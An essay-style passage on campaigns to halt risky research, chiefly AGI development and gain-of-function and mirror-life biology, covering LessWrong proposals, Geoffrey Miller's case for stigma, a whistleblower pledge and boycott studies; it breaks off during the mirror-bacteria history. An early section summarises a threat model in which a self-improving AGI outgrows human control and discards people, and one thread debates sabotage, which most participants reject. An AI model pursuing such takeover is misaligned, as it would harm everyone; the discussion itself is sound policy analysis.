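# Stopping dangerous research by discrediting it: reputational campaigns in AI and biosecurity

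## What it means to stop research by discrediting it

A discrediting campaign is an organised effort to stop a project by damaging its reputation with the people it depends on. For most research, these supporting groups include funders, staff, the university or company that hosts the project, local residents, the officials who permit it, and customers who may buy what it produces. Any of these groups can withdraw its support, so critics who have no legal power over a project can still try to stop it by persuading them to do so.

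For decades, activists have tried to discredit animal laboratories, nuclear power stations and trials of genetically modified crops. The hardest cases are those in which campaigners believe the research could kill people on a very large scale, because the harm done by even an ugly method can then seem small by comparison. Most of these cases come from artificial intelligence and biosecurity, the effort to prevent outbreaks, whether from nature, accidents or weapons.

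### What the campaigners fear

Gain-of-function research means experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Virologists do this work to learn which mutations would make an animal virus dangerous to people, so that they can watch for those mutations in the wild and prepare vaccines. In the best-known experiments, which two teams published in 2012, a bird flu virus gained the ability to pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Critics fear that such a virus could escape in the body of an infected worker, or that someone could follow the published method to make a weapon. An infection that spreads from person to person does not stay near the laboratory where it began. Defenders reply that similar viruses may arise in nature anyway, and that ignorance of them has a cost too. (Some biologists have a related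 fear about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses.)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of it. In the early 2010s the main source of warnings about both was the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, set out the institute's argument in order to reject it. According to the argument, if someone builds an advanced AGI without first proving that its design is safe, the system will probably improve itself very quickly until it far exceeds human ability. Its design would come from the vast range of possible minds,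 most of which would not pursue the complicated and fragile set of things that people value. The system would therefore probably not keep people around, even if it was not malicious.

Few people at the time thought this was imminent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky (2012) summarised the institute's position as "some chance" of AGI within 20 to 100 years. But the argument has an exception, which Carl Shulman (2011) of the Singularity Institute took from the philosopher David Chalmers. Humanity might be able to build such a machine but decide not to, or decide to go slowly. Chalmers called reasons of this kind "motivational defeaters", and a discrediting campaign is a deliberate attempt to create one.

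### The 2012 proposal

The idea came up on LessWrong, a forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote, because of an investment in Vicarious, a young company that wanted to build machine intelligence on the computational principles of the human brain. On 21 August 2012, the company announced that it had raised $15 million in a funding round led by Good Ventures, the investment firm of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (Vicarious, 2012). Peter Thiel's Founders Fund also took part.

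The next day a user called lincolnquirk opened a thread titled *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. Lincolnquirk asked readers to suppose that this investment set off $450 million of similar ones over ten years, and that a third of the money went to basic AGI research. That would pay for about 1,500 person-years of work, at the $100,000 per person per year that the post's figures imply. Lincolnquirk asked whether anyone could turn public perception around or reduce the number of capable researchers, and admitted to being very scared. Another reader thought the sum was small, since perhaps 10,000 people already worked in AI-related fields and had together put in something like 150,000 person-years. A third objected that most of that work had little to do with AGI.

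A commenter, not lincolnquirk or the Singularity Institute, proposed using reputation. The commenter argued that if enough people understood the danger, funding an AGI project without a safety plan would be a public relations disaster for the companies involved. The campaign need not cost much. A few hundred volunteers in each big city could put on business suits, cover themselves in happy-face stickers and ask strangers whether they had seen a missing robot. In the story, the robot had been trying to make its owner happy, which explained the stickers. The volunteers would then hand out pamphlets on AGI safety. The commenter wrote that when many people fear something, they tend to push for regulation and scare off investors.

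The commenter's plan was amateurish and narrower than its tone suggests. The commenter wanted to make AGI *without a safety plan* disreputable, and would have counted a company that adopted serious precautions as a success. A reader responded more sharply to lincolnquirk's wish to change public perception, pointing out that the post contained no counter-argument to the investors' optimism and asking whether lincolnquirk actually disagreed with them or was "looking for a way to create a mass delusion".

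### From a claim to a closed laboratory

Behind the stickers is a causal chain, and every discrediting campaign relies on some version of it:

1. A claim about the project reaches a supporting group.
2. The group's view of the project changes.
3. The group withdraws money, labour or permission.
4. The project stops, pauses, changes or moves.

Each step can fail. The first fails more often than campaigners think, because people who already worry about a risk overestimate how many others have heard of it. A later LessWrong post, *MIRI strategy*, complained that the institute had never produced a pamphlet or video for people without technical training, though the poster thought persuading large numbers of them was realistic. Staff can also be hard to reach because they don't know enough about their own project. *Convince programmers to refuse to work on risky AGI projects*, by the commenter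 who proposed the stickers, observed that employees sometimes see only a small part of a project and hear confident reassurance from management about the rest. An engineer may accept that unsafe AGI is dangerous without realising that the warning applies to their own work. The post suggested written guidance on how to recognise an unsafe project from inside, perhaps with a confidential hotline.

A claim can fail at this step because it does not persuade, as happened with Goertzel. He could restate the institute's argument and agreed that it made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them. A less obvious failure occurs when the claim persuades people but raises the project's standing, because a warning that a technology could overturn the world also implies that it is powerful. Cari Tuna, the president of the Good Ventures Foundation, said in the Vicarious announcement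 that it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world". A funder who thinks in those terms can take a warning about AGI as a reason to quickly back a team it trusts.

Some groups believe the warning and carry on anyway. Shulman noted that a lead in AI might turn into overwhelming military advantage, which gives states a motive to race even when they see the danger. If a government expects a rival to build the technology regardless, withdrawing looks like a sacrifice that makes no one safer. The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, calls the contest over AGI a suicide race because he thinks that, unlike in an arms race, the winner would end up no better off than the loser. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives.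 Still, a campaign for withdrawal has to convince a government that racing is a mistake, as well as that the research is dangerous. Private investors can face a similar problem. In the LessWrong discussion of *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, one reader guessed that a backer of Vicarious might hold a share precisely to have leverage over the company if its work became risky, which would make selling the share irresponsible.

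Whether withholding labour can stop research depends partly on how many people must refuse to work. A commenter proposed that programmers refuse unsafe work, and rightly observed that people with their skills were in such demand that refusing one job would do them little harm. The essayist gwern replied that herding programmers is like herding cats, and doubted that the plan could work if it needed more than about 100,000 of them. The commenter answered with the size of the whole American profession, 1.2 to 1.45 million people, and guessed that a majority might already have heard of the danger, since LessWrong had received about eight visits for each of them. But one person can make many visits, and the site had some 13,000 registered users. The plan also didn't need the whole profession. An estimate in lincolnquirk's thread put the number of people working in AI-related fields at about 10,000,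 a tenth of gwern's limit. A project needs only some of those people, and each refusal hurts it more because it has so few others to recruit.

The last step fails if another funder steps in, the staff move to a company less concerned about criticism, or the work continues under a less conspicuous name. For someone who fears a catastrophe, this displacement may be no improvement, and it may be worse if the new host is more secretive.

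Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeded half the time. A campaign aimed at a single supporting group would then change the project's course one time in sixteen. If the campaign approached five groups, each able to halt the work alone and each deciding independently, the chance would rise to about 28 per cent. Real groups do not decide independently, partly because funders and university presidents read the same newspapers, and few projects have five groups that can each halt them. The example still suggests why campaigners look for the one group that the project cannot replace.

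### Charges and means

A campaign can allege that the work is dangerous, that it is worthless, or that the people doing it cannot be trusted. The LessWrong proposals relied on the charge of danger. Karnofsky's public objections to the Singularity Institute are an example of the charge of low value. One outcome he foresaw was that the institute's supporters would find his objections valid and withdraw some support, freeing the money for better uses. He was not trying to close the institute, and said he would be content with whatever the merits of the arguments produced, but a hostile campaign also uses public criticism to drive away donors. Critics often raise distrust by comparison. Tegmark declined to judge whether the industry's case for scaling up quickly was self-serving, but remarked that tobacco and oil companies had also found creative arguments against regulation.

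Critics of gain-of-function research can call a virology experiment both dangerous and pointless without contradicting themselves. But an AGI project that cannot work cannot produce a superintelligence, so the two charges conflict. If a campaigner tells investors that an AGI company is selling a fantasy and tells the public that it may end the world, someone will eventually hear both claims and notice the contradiction.

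Any of the charges can spread through rumour, public argument or stigma. A rumour is an unverified claim that passes from person to person and may turn out true or false. Public argument puts a claim and its grounds where anyone can read them, usually with a named author. Stigma is a shared judgement that taking part in something disgraces a person, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller later proposed using it against AI development. These means differ in how easily the target can respond. A company can rebut a published argument, and may even win, but it cannot easily rebut a rumour because there is no author to debate. Stigma can outlast the reasons people first gave for it, since a young scientist may avoid a field because colleagues would disapprove, without knowing or caring why.

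### Law, litigation and sabotage

Campaigners can't compel the supporting groups to comply, but statutes, licence refusals and court orders bind even people who think the critics are wrong. To get a court order, though, a plaintiff needs a legal claim as well as a good reason. In practice, campaigns and law overlap. The sticker commenter hoped that public fear would lead to regulation, and a lawsuit can damage a company's reputation even if it fails. Law also limits campaigners. The same commenter noted that any message about a particular company would have to comply with libel law.

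Sabotage stops research without anyone's consent. One reader in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* asked how close AGI would have to be before an "ecoterrorist strategy" made sense, and most of those who answered opposed it at any distance likely to arise in practice. The commenter who wanted the public relations disaster gave the fullest reply, arguing that researchers who feared sabotage would work in secret and outsiders would wrongly conclude that they had stopped. The public would side with the victims and might come to see everyone who warned about AGI as a terrorist. Stopping one project would also achieve very little, because there would be many others in many countries, indefinitely. Another reader added that nobody could tell in advance which project to fear, since thousands of ambitious ones fail. Only the objections about violence are specific to sabotage, since secrecy,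 the number of projects and the difficulty of picking the right one are also problems for a discrediting campaign.

The warning about cranks came from a reader in this exchange, who wrote that it would be a catastrophe for the community if anyone associated with LessWrong or the Singularity Institute did anything to hinder any research. At best, the community would be labeled cranks, "more than now", and at worst it would have to deal with the FBI. The subject was sabotage, but the warning was worded broadly enough to cover handing out leaflets. Another reader replied sarcastically that it was evidently better to let a machine turn the universe into paperclips than to have the community looked on poorly. The paperclip machine is the standard example of a superintelligence with a trivial goal.

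The sarcasm has some force, because preventing a catastrophe matters far more than avoiding embarrassment. But people without legal power have little to work with besides their reputation. Once a funder has decided the critics are cranks, the second step of the chain fails for every later claim they make, including the true ones. The thread offers slight evidence for this worry. One participant wrote that comments like these made it seem likelier that LessWrong was home to a dangerous doomsday cult, and another threatened to leave to avoid the association. Two anonymous reactions prove little about the wider public, but these came from people who had chosen to read the site, before anyone had hindered anything.

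### How a campaign can end

Since the fourth step has several possible results, "did it work?" is too blunt a question. A campaign can leave the project in one of five conditions:

- Stopped: the work ends, and nobody takes it up elsewhere.
- Paused: the work halts under a moratorium, an agreed or imposed pause on a kind of research, and may resume.
- Redesigned: the work continues in a form meant to be safer.
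- Displaced: the work continues elsewhere, under another name or with another sponsor.
- Unaffected: the work goes on as before.

The same project can pass through several of these outcomes. A pause may end in a redesign, or research that seemed to have stopped may turn out years later to have moved elsewhere unnoticed. Which outcome counts as success also depends on the campaigner's goal. Someone who wants safety plans will be satisfied with a redesign, while someone who wants no AGI at all will regard it as a defeat.

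When a project stops, the campaign against it may not be the reason. One reader of lincolnquirk's thread thought that if AGI was not yet feasible, its funding might follow the same course as nanotechnology funding. By that reader's account, money meant for molecule-sized robots ended up paying for chemistry. Had the same happened with AGI, the money would have moved to ordinary machine learning without any campaign, but a campaign running at the time could have been credited with the change.

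## The case for stigmatising the project and its staff

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued at length that stigma could stop AI research. He made the case in a May 2023 essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which asked how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by January 2043. If enough people came to see AI research as evil, Miller argued, the field could lose its staff, investors and suppliers, and AGI would be much less likely to arrive by that date. Many forecasters, he wrote, treat the question mainly as one of technical difficulty and assume that money and talent will keep flowing in.

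In 2023 he predicted such a backlash but took no position on whether it would be good. By 2025 he was advocating it, and in forum comments that year he called for stigmatising everyone associated with developing AGI or superintelligence and said campaigners should denounce them as traitors to the human species. He ruled out violence both times, arguing in 2023 that activists who use it lose their moral standing.

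### Why stigma might work

Miller argues from moral psychology that people tend to regard harmful things as evil, and that treating them as evil limits how far the harm spreads. He thinks humans evolved to do this well, and that they judge people this way as much as actions or impersonal forces like market competition. He also argues that parents denounce anyone who threatens their child and rally others against that person, and that if they don't, onlookers assume there was no real threat. He concludes that a campaigner who says AI companies are gambling with everyone's children, but won't condemn the people doing it, will not be believed.

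Condemning people isn't always necessary for a warning to be taken seriously, though some audiences may require it. Doctors persuaded much of the public that smoking kills without calling every tobacco farmer evil.

Miller also thinks stigma is faster than law. Voters have to wait for elections, AI companies can lobby against regulation, and treaties take years, whereas anyone can start criticising an AI developer today. He thinks laws depend on stigma too. Governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after mustard gas had horrified people in the First World War, and to restrict human cloning after the public had turned against it in the 1990s. Conversely, cannabis was legalised as disapproval of it faded.

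Chemical weapons are a weaker example than he suggests. They quickly provoked revulsion, but research on them continued for decades. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but left states free to develop and stockpile them, and governments did not agree on a full ban until the 1990s.

Miller's last premise is that campaigners can take away the admiration that comes with an AI developer's job, even though they can't take away the salary or shares. He expects this to hurt more in AI than elsewhere, because AI researchers are used to being admired and have little experience of being hated. They could also move easily to gaming or cybersecurity.

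This premise is in tension with his complaint in 2025 that AI companies were paying people hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year, enough to make them ignore their ethical qualms. Someone who stays in a job they think may help cause human extinction already has a better reason to leave than other people's disapproval, and hasn't acted on it. Stigma is more likely to work on people who have never thought about the danger and on students who haven't yet chosen a field. One reader of the 2023 essay thought moral concern was already keeping recruits out of the industry, since many able people in the circles around LessWrong would probably be building more powerful AI if they didn't believe it could kill everyone.

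Disapproval also has to come from people whose opinion matters to the developer. A commenter pointed out in 2025 that AI developers mostly mix with other developers and like-minded enthusiasts in Silicon Valley, who won't shun them. Miller answered that the campaign should come from everyone who knows a developer personally. In his 2023 essay, he imagined parents disowning their adult children, spouses filing for divorce and landlords refusing to rent. He gave no evidence that families would go that far over a legal and well-paid job.

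### What would set it off

Miller expected the backlash to start mainly in response to AI's more ordinary harms, rather than from arguments about superintelligence alone. He thought two centuries of stories, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, would help because they have made people distrust artificial minds.

The trigger he explained most fully is unemployment. AI that processes information was improving faster than robots, so he expected lawyers, accountants, journalists and software engineers to lose work before manual workers did. These professionals are educated and politically active, and unemployment would give them time to organise. Some would have savings to live on, and many would worry about their children's prospects. He thought this was 5 to 20 years away. He also expected disgust at sexual uses of AI, such as faked pornography of real people and chatbots that imitate a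 neighbour or former lover. He expected outrage at violence too, for instance if terrorists used AI-guided drones for a mass shooting.

One reader objected that the argument about sex would also imply that the public should have banned the internet and video games long ago. Another accepted that a backlash was likely but thought it would be directed at misuse of narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task, while most of the danger lay in AGI. A law against faked pornography could satisfy most of the angry people and leave AGI research untouched. Miller wants these different grievances to combine into one judgement about the whole field. That is possible, but each grievance also has its own narrower remedy.

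### How it would reach the money

Miller expects the stigma to spread by association from researchers to the other groups that support their work. Many investors already avoid weapons, tobacco, gambling and pornography, and some funds screen companies on environmental, social and governance criteria, to which they could add AI. In Miller's view, if a large listed company owned or backed a disgraced AI laboratory, some investors would sell its shares, the price would fall, and the company might have to choose between the laboratory and its shareholders. Suppliers would then worry about their own reputations, and an AI company might struggle to find cloud computing, chips, a bank or a respectable law firm.

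Finally, stigma would help enforce the law. Miller argues that a ban on AGI would not need a world government watching every computer, because people who thought the work was evil would report colleagues and neighbours who did it.

However, the industries he uses to illustrate investors' distaste are all still in business. Many funds refuse to own tobacco shares, but other people buy them. A commenter on the essay made the same objection, pointing out that pornography is mildly stigmatised but makes a great deal of money and employs plenty of talented people. The commenter thought stigma would seriously hinder AI only if it were nearly universal and about as strong as the stigma against incest, so that a person could hardly find anyone willing to discuss the subject. Cryptocurrency and the gene-editing method CRISPR had both provoked outrage, but both still had large communities making progress.

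Miller replied that pornography is cheap to make. It takes only a few performers, a small crew and thousands of dollars' worth of equipment, so disapproval cannot stop it at any single point. Advanced AI needs tens of millions of dollars, skilled staff who stay for years and large amounts of computing power, and the groups that provide these can withhold them.

He is right about this difference, and it means that a stigma too weak to end pornography might still slow an AI company. But his argument depends on cost, and a given AI system tends to become cheaper to build. A further comment suggested cybercrime as a harder comparison, since it takes more skill than pornography, carries more stigma, and still flourishes in countries whose governments tolerate or support it. The commenter who had raised pornography also worried that decisions in a disgraced AI industry would be left to people who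 were comfortable working in secret.

Miller's own examples partly support that worry. He argues that stigma held back behaviour genetics and intelligence research by deterring students, cutting off government money and keeping papers out of leading journals. He also says the researchers who stayed in such fields became unusually disagreeable and self-sufficient, and learned to cope with hostility. If both claims are true, stigma shrinks a field and leaves it to the people who care least what others think. That may not matter much for intelligence research, but in a field that could cause a catastrophe, the remaining staff would be less likely to heed warnings.

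### The whistleblower pledge

Ten years before Miller's essay, a LessWrong post proposed a way to pressure secret projects, which the public can't stigmatise because it doesn't know about them. *Snowdenizing UFAI* (2013) is named after Edward Snowden, the contractor who had just leaked documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), and "unfriendly AI", the forum's term for an AGI whose goals are unsafe for people. The poster thought American defence and intelligence agencies were leading candidates to build AGI and would probably ignore or suppress warnings from their own staff.

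Under the proposed pledge, AGI researchers would promise to fight unsafe AGI development through internal channels, with outside allies or, if necessary, by telling the public. Formal signatures were optional, as long as everyone knew that serious researchers held this view.

The poster's main aim was to make managers fear leaks. After Snowden's leaks, the agencies began to require two people to be present when anyone opened sensitive files, and the poster expected stricter vetting to turn away otherwise suitable candidates. Precautions like these slow down all of an organisation's work. If AGI researchers were known to favour whistleblowing, the managers of a secret project would have to either hire them and watch them closely, or reject them and recruit from a smaller pool. Either way the project would take longer, even if nobody leaked anything.

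Several readers objected that the government would hire researchers who did not take the pledge, so the pledge would mainly reduce the share of people on the project who cared about safety at all. One reader thought the plan might work if almost everyone signed, but saw no way to achieve that. Another expected secretive organisations to welcome the pledge, because they could use it to identify people not to employ. This reader suggested that people without the skills to build AGI should instead promise financial support to anyone who suffered for exposing its dangers, and the poster liked the idea.

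The poster defended the approach by arguing that very few people could make progress on AGI, so a project could not easily replace those deterred by the stigma. The poster also hoped to set the norm while the field was tiny, so that later recruits would adopt it.

The poster accepted that this defence would work only for a limited time. As computers improved, ordinary scientists would be able to do what had once required exceptional ones, and a project could then fill its jobs with people who had never worried about safety.

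The thread kept returning to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists investigated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before they tested the bomb. One reader mentioned this to show that secret projects do not always ignore danger. It also shows why the choice of staff matters, because somebody on the inside had to take the question seriously, and a stigmatised project would lose such people. The poster drew a different lesson, that the project might have gone more slowly if physicists had spoken out against atomic weapons in the 1930s and made refusal a norm.

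Readers also questioned the argument about fear of leaks. One noted that about 5 million Americans held high security clearances, and guessed that 10 or 20 of them had leaked for ethical reasons in two decades. On those figures, managers have little reason to worry. The poster answered that they worry anyway, and the new rules at the NSA suggest that one spectacular case is enough to make them do so. Another reader observed that fear would slow a careful project as much as a reckless one. If some countries had more reason than others to distrust their researchers, the pledge would mainly help those countries' rivals.

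### Evidence from corporate boycotts

Sociologists who study consumer boycotts have more data than Miller or the 2013 poster had on whether a damaged reputation changes what an organisation does. Miller doubted that a boycott of the big technology companies could succeed, because hundreds of millions of people would not give up Gmail or Windows. The commenter he was arguing with thought a boycott would be easier than ostracism and would end the race by destroying the companies' revenue. Both assumed that boycotts work by reducing sales, but the research suggests that this is usually not how they work.

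The main study is Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). King studied boycotts of American corporations that major national newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Firms conceded more often when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if the firm's reputation had already been declining. King had expected an earlier fall in sales to make firms more vulnerable too, but according to a business school summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, it made no significant difference.

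The same summary reports 53 concessions among 144 firms (37 per cent), but Scholars Strategy Network's profile of the researcher, *Brayden King*, gives a rate of 25 per cent for the same study. The difference may come from how concessions were counted, such as by firm or by boycott. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes a later project that followed 300 large corporations from 1993 to 2009 and found 210 boycotts, about 22 per cent of which ended in a concession. A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and roughly a third of prominent boycotts win a concession.

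The rate for all boycotts must be lower, because these samples contain only the ones that newspapers covered. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) acknowledge that many boycotts probably received little or no coverage, and think it likely that the targeted firms didn't respond to them. Even their sample includes some obscure cases, such as the American String Teachers Association's 1996 call for a boycott of Burger King over a commercial that made cello players look nerdy.

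Studies of share prices are less consistent. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) examined how investors reacted to boycotts from the same period. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), the average target lost half a per cent of its value after the announcement and then about 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. But a 1997 study by researchers at Florida Atlantic University, described in Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers*, found that targets gained an average of 0.76 per cent on the day the news came out. The evidence that boycotts frighten investors is therefore weaker than the evidence that publicity makes managers give way.

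The size of a protest seems to matter less than the press coverage it gets. BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines* reports that, across 342 protests against companies, share prices fell by a tenth of a per cent for every paragraph of coverage in *The New York Times*, while the number of protesters had no effect. This supports Miller against the critic who demanded a nearly universal stigma, because a company can give way while most of the public is indifferent if the press is interested and its managers worry about their reputation.

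Most boycotts ask a firm for something much easier to give up than its main business. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist, and Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. A campaign against a laboratory's main line of research asks for far more, and nothing in King's work suggests that a quarter of firms would close their central business to protect their reputation. The findings apply better to demands for redesign, such as a safety plan or the end of one especially risky experiment.

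Research projects also differ in how much they resemble these firms. King studied large, publicly traded corporations, many with famous brands. An AI company that sells to consumers is similarly exposed, and a university has donors and applicants to consider. A secret military project has no customers or share price, and its managers need to satisfy only a few officials. The whistleblower pledge was meant for projects of this kind, and the boycott studies provide almost no evidence about them.

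In King's 2011 study, firms near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies attracted 4.4 times as much boycott coverage as unranked firms. In his earlier work, however, companies already struggling with their image gave in more readily. Attacks on an admired AI company would therefore make a good news story, but the company might still feel secure enough to refuse its critics' demands.

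An AI company under attack could also change the subject, publicising its medical research without replying to the charge that its main product is dangerous. McDonnell and King examined 221 cases in which a boycott targeted a firm, and counted the firm's press releases about charity, the environment and other good works. The average rose from about 2.4 in the six months before a boycott to 3.4 in the six months after, and none of the later releases mentioned the boycott.

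Companies may also have learned to wait out boycotts. By 2017 there were so many that King wondered whether the public could pay attention to any of them for long, and he suggested in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that some firms would do better to wait for them to pass. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) also argues that overuse was weakening the tactic.

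When activists achieved more, it often took years. Nike denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories through much of the 1980s and 1990s, softened after campus protests, and adopted a code of conduct for the factories in 1999. King and his colleagues found that companies under pressure often set up a social responsibility committee or began publishing reports, perhaps just to protect themselves. The committees then acquired staff who believed in the cause, sometimes former activists, and the company became easier to influence. This is good evidence that pressure on reputation can change an organisation, but it doesn't support Miller's hope that stigma would work quickly.

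### How wide the stigma should be

The Nike case is relevant to a dispute among people who agree that AI developers deserve stigma. In 2025 Miller called for stigmatising everyone associated with AGI. A commenter replied that those *responsible* for frontier development, meaning work on the most capable systems, should face serious social consequences, but that "associated" was far too broad. It could include engineers working on self-driving cars and even people trying to stop AGI. The commenter conceded that the public will never perfectly understand who causes what, but said campaigners can at least try to direct its anger at the right people.

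Miller largely agreed. He did not object to self-driving cars or better matchmaking apps, and wished there were clearer words to separate such products from attempts to build what he called a "Sand God". Stigmatising only those attempts is easier to defend, because it is fairer and leaves engineers respectable work to move to. But it somewhat weakens his 2023 forecast, which depended on disgust spreading to anyone associated with the field.

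The two did not settle what to do about safety researchers at AI companies. Miller counts them among the wrongdoers because he thinks their work mostly gives the companies good publicity. He may be right about some of them, but a sceptic could have said the same of the employees who made Nike and similar firms more responsive to activists. If a campaign drives such people out, it loses whatever influence they had.

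Another disagreement was over whether to condemn people or their work. One commenter was willing to tell a researcher that the work was evil, and to call some industry leaders evil, but not to apply the word to every junior employee. Calling someone evil ends the conversation and makes it harder for that person to change their mind gradually. Another commenter, who had joined protests outside AI companies, supported a stigma but feared being wrong about individuals, because people who have been ostracised can't easily restore their reputations. Miller answered that people worried about AI had talked politely with developers for a decade, and some had joined the companies, without slowing anything down. He wanted to polarise the issue while that could still help.

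One of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise joined the discussion, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Other commenters had already been debating whether Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, was evil or an ordinary careerist, and one had drawn a parallel with AI staff. The researcher, much of whose extended family had died in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent, doubted that stigmatisation would work, and did not want to deal with people who talked that way.

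That is one person's reaction, and a campaign might deter others who never post a reply. But Miller's plan depends on some developers taking evidence to the campaigners who had been calling them evil. Once developers have felt enough shame, he wants to offer them redemption if they leave, expose what they have seen and join the fight against superintelligence.

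## The case for persuading the researchers themselves

Many critics of stigma share Miller's fear of the research but expect a field to stop only when its own members decide to. Researchers choose what to propose, review one another's grant applications and train the next generation, so work they no longer want to do tends to end without anyone enforcing a rule. These critics think attacking researchers makes that decision less likely, because people under attack defend their work.

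### Changing what researchers want

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), the risk researcher Seth Baum distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic measures for getting AI developers to choose designs that are safe and good for society. Extrinsic measures are constraints or incentives that outsiders impose, such as a regulation forbidding a design or a payment for adopting one. They are meant to work even on researchers who would rather do something else, so someone usually has to check for compliance and punish cheating. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build the safer design.

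Baum thinks most efforts have relied on extrinsic measures and neglected how researchers would react to them. He points out that laws requiring people to clean up after their dogs generally succeed even though the authorities rarely enforce them. But some people believe a constitutional amendment against flag burning would lead more Americans to burn flags in protest. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes his similar worry that researchers might respond to AI regulation by looking for ways around it.

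These examples show how a backlash could happen, but not how often one does. The United States has never adopted the flag amendment, so nobody knows what would follow. Baum took his examples from other fields because there was little research on promoting safe AI.

He gives more practical advice on intrinsic measures. As Everitt and his co-authors summarise it, researchers who care about safety should form groups and hold conferences to make that concern normal. Car manufacturers and the military could be useful allies, because they want safe AI and researchers want their funding. Campaigners should avoid describing AGI as a winner-take-all race, since that implies somebody wins. They should describe AI researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and reassure them that a focus on safety doesn't threaten their jobs. They could ask researchers to say publicly that they care about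 safety, and remind them when they fall short. People dislike acting against what they have said they believe, and some will come to believe it to resolve the discomfort.

The last suggestion involves some embarrassment, and Baum also lists stigma among the intrinsic measures. But he would stigmatize AI that is not beneficial, whereas Miller wants to stigmatize the people building it. This difference matters because researchers who come to regard a kind of system as shameful will avoid it of their own accord. If outsiders try to shame researchers who think they have done nothing wrong, the stigma is just another penalty, and the researchers may react as the flag burners would.

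### Whether hostility closes off persuasion

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety, made a similar argument about individual conversations in a comment on LessWrong. He imagined someone who fears AGI walking up to a researcher and saying "Screw you for hastening the apocalypse", and the researcher telling them to go away. Byrnes worried mainly that the researcher would then believe they had heard the argument and that it was stupid, which would make them more likely to dismiss a better version from somebody else.

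Byrnes wrote that if he had a magic wand, he might wish for the top AGI researchers to stop, at least until work on safety had made more progress. He thought the best way to achieve this was to explain the danger well, argue in good faith when the subject came up, and do research that might make the arguments more rigorous. He accepted that campaigners could be blunter with researchers who already believed AGI would be catastrophic. He also worried about who a hostile movement would attract, since he saw almost no overlap between people who enjoy sabotaging enemies and people he would want as colleagues.

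He conceded, awkwardly for his own side, that some reasonable people have followed all the arguments about catastrophe from AGI and still put the probability below 10 per cent. Explaining the case politely won't stop them if they already understand it. A campaigner could try to convince a researcher who says 5 per cent that this is far too high a chance to take, but that is an argument about acceptable risk, and the researcher may weigh the risk against large benefits.

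The dispute was still going in 2026, when a forum post called *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argued that talk of enemies could make a catastrophe more likely, because groups that expect to be destroyed by each other stop looking for arrangements that suit both. One commenter worried that developers who are told often enough that they are evil may come to believe it and act that way.

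Other commenters defended hostility. One wrote that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity have to be stopped, and that no compromise with them is possible. Another imagined a group that does harm while honestly believing it does good. This commenter suggested that anger might rouse the people being harmed more easily than a calm statement of disagreement, and that an angry message need not contain any lies.

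A good reply to Byrnes is that hostility may lose the campaign some support in the laboratories but gain it more among voters. This is consistent with everything he says about conversations with researchers. Which group's support matters more depends on whose consent the project needs. Byrnes's advice is most useful in fields where the project needs the consent of the researchers themselves, and mirror life is the best example.

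### How the builders of mirror life changed their minds

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one. For example, it builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Ireland (2026) explains in *Danger in the mirror* that such a cell should in theory work exactly like an ordinary one, because its parts would all fit one another.

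Chemists recognized the danger of mirror life early. In 1992 a team in California made the mirror image of an HIV enzyme, and two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, wrote a response. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse, 2024) quotes their warning that escaped mirror life would have a "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. They added that anyone planning to make it should expect trouble from the public, politicians and their own peers, but very little followed over the next three decades. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, says that a mirror microbe had seemed too far beyond what chemists could make.

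In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Northern Virginia thinking up ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who helped pioneer synthetic cells, recalled that everybody there "thought this was cool". The project might teach them how to design a cell or how life began, and mirror microbes might manufacture drugs that the immune system would leave alone. Glass also recalled that the group included no immunologists or infectious-disease specialists.

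The NSF awarded a grant that year to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. Ireland puts the grant at $4 million, McCarty and Moorhouse at $3 million. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the recipients. Chinese, German and European funders also supported mirror biology.

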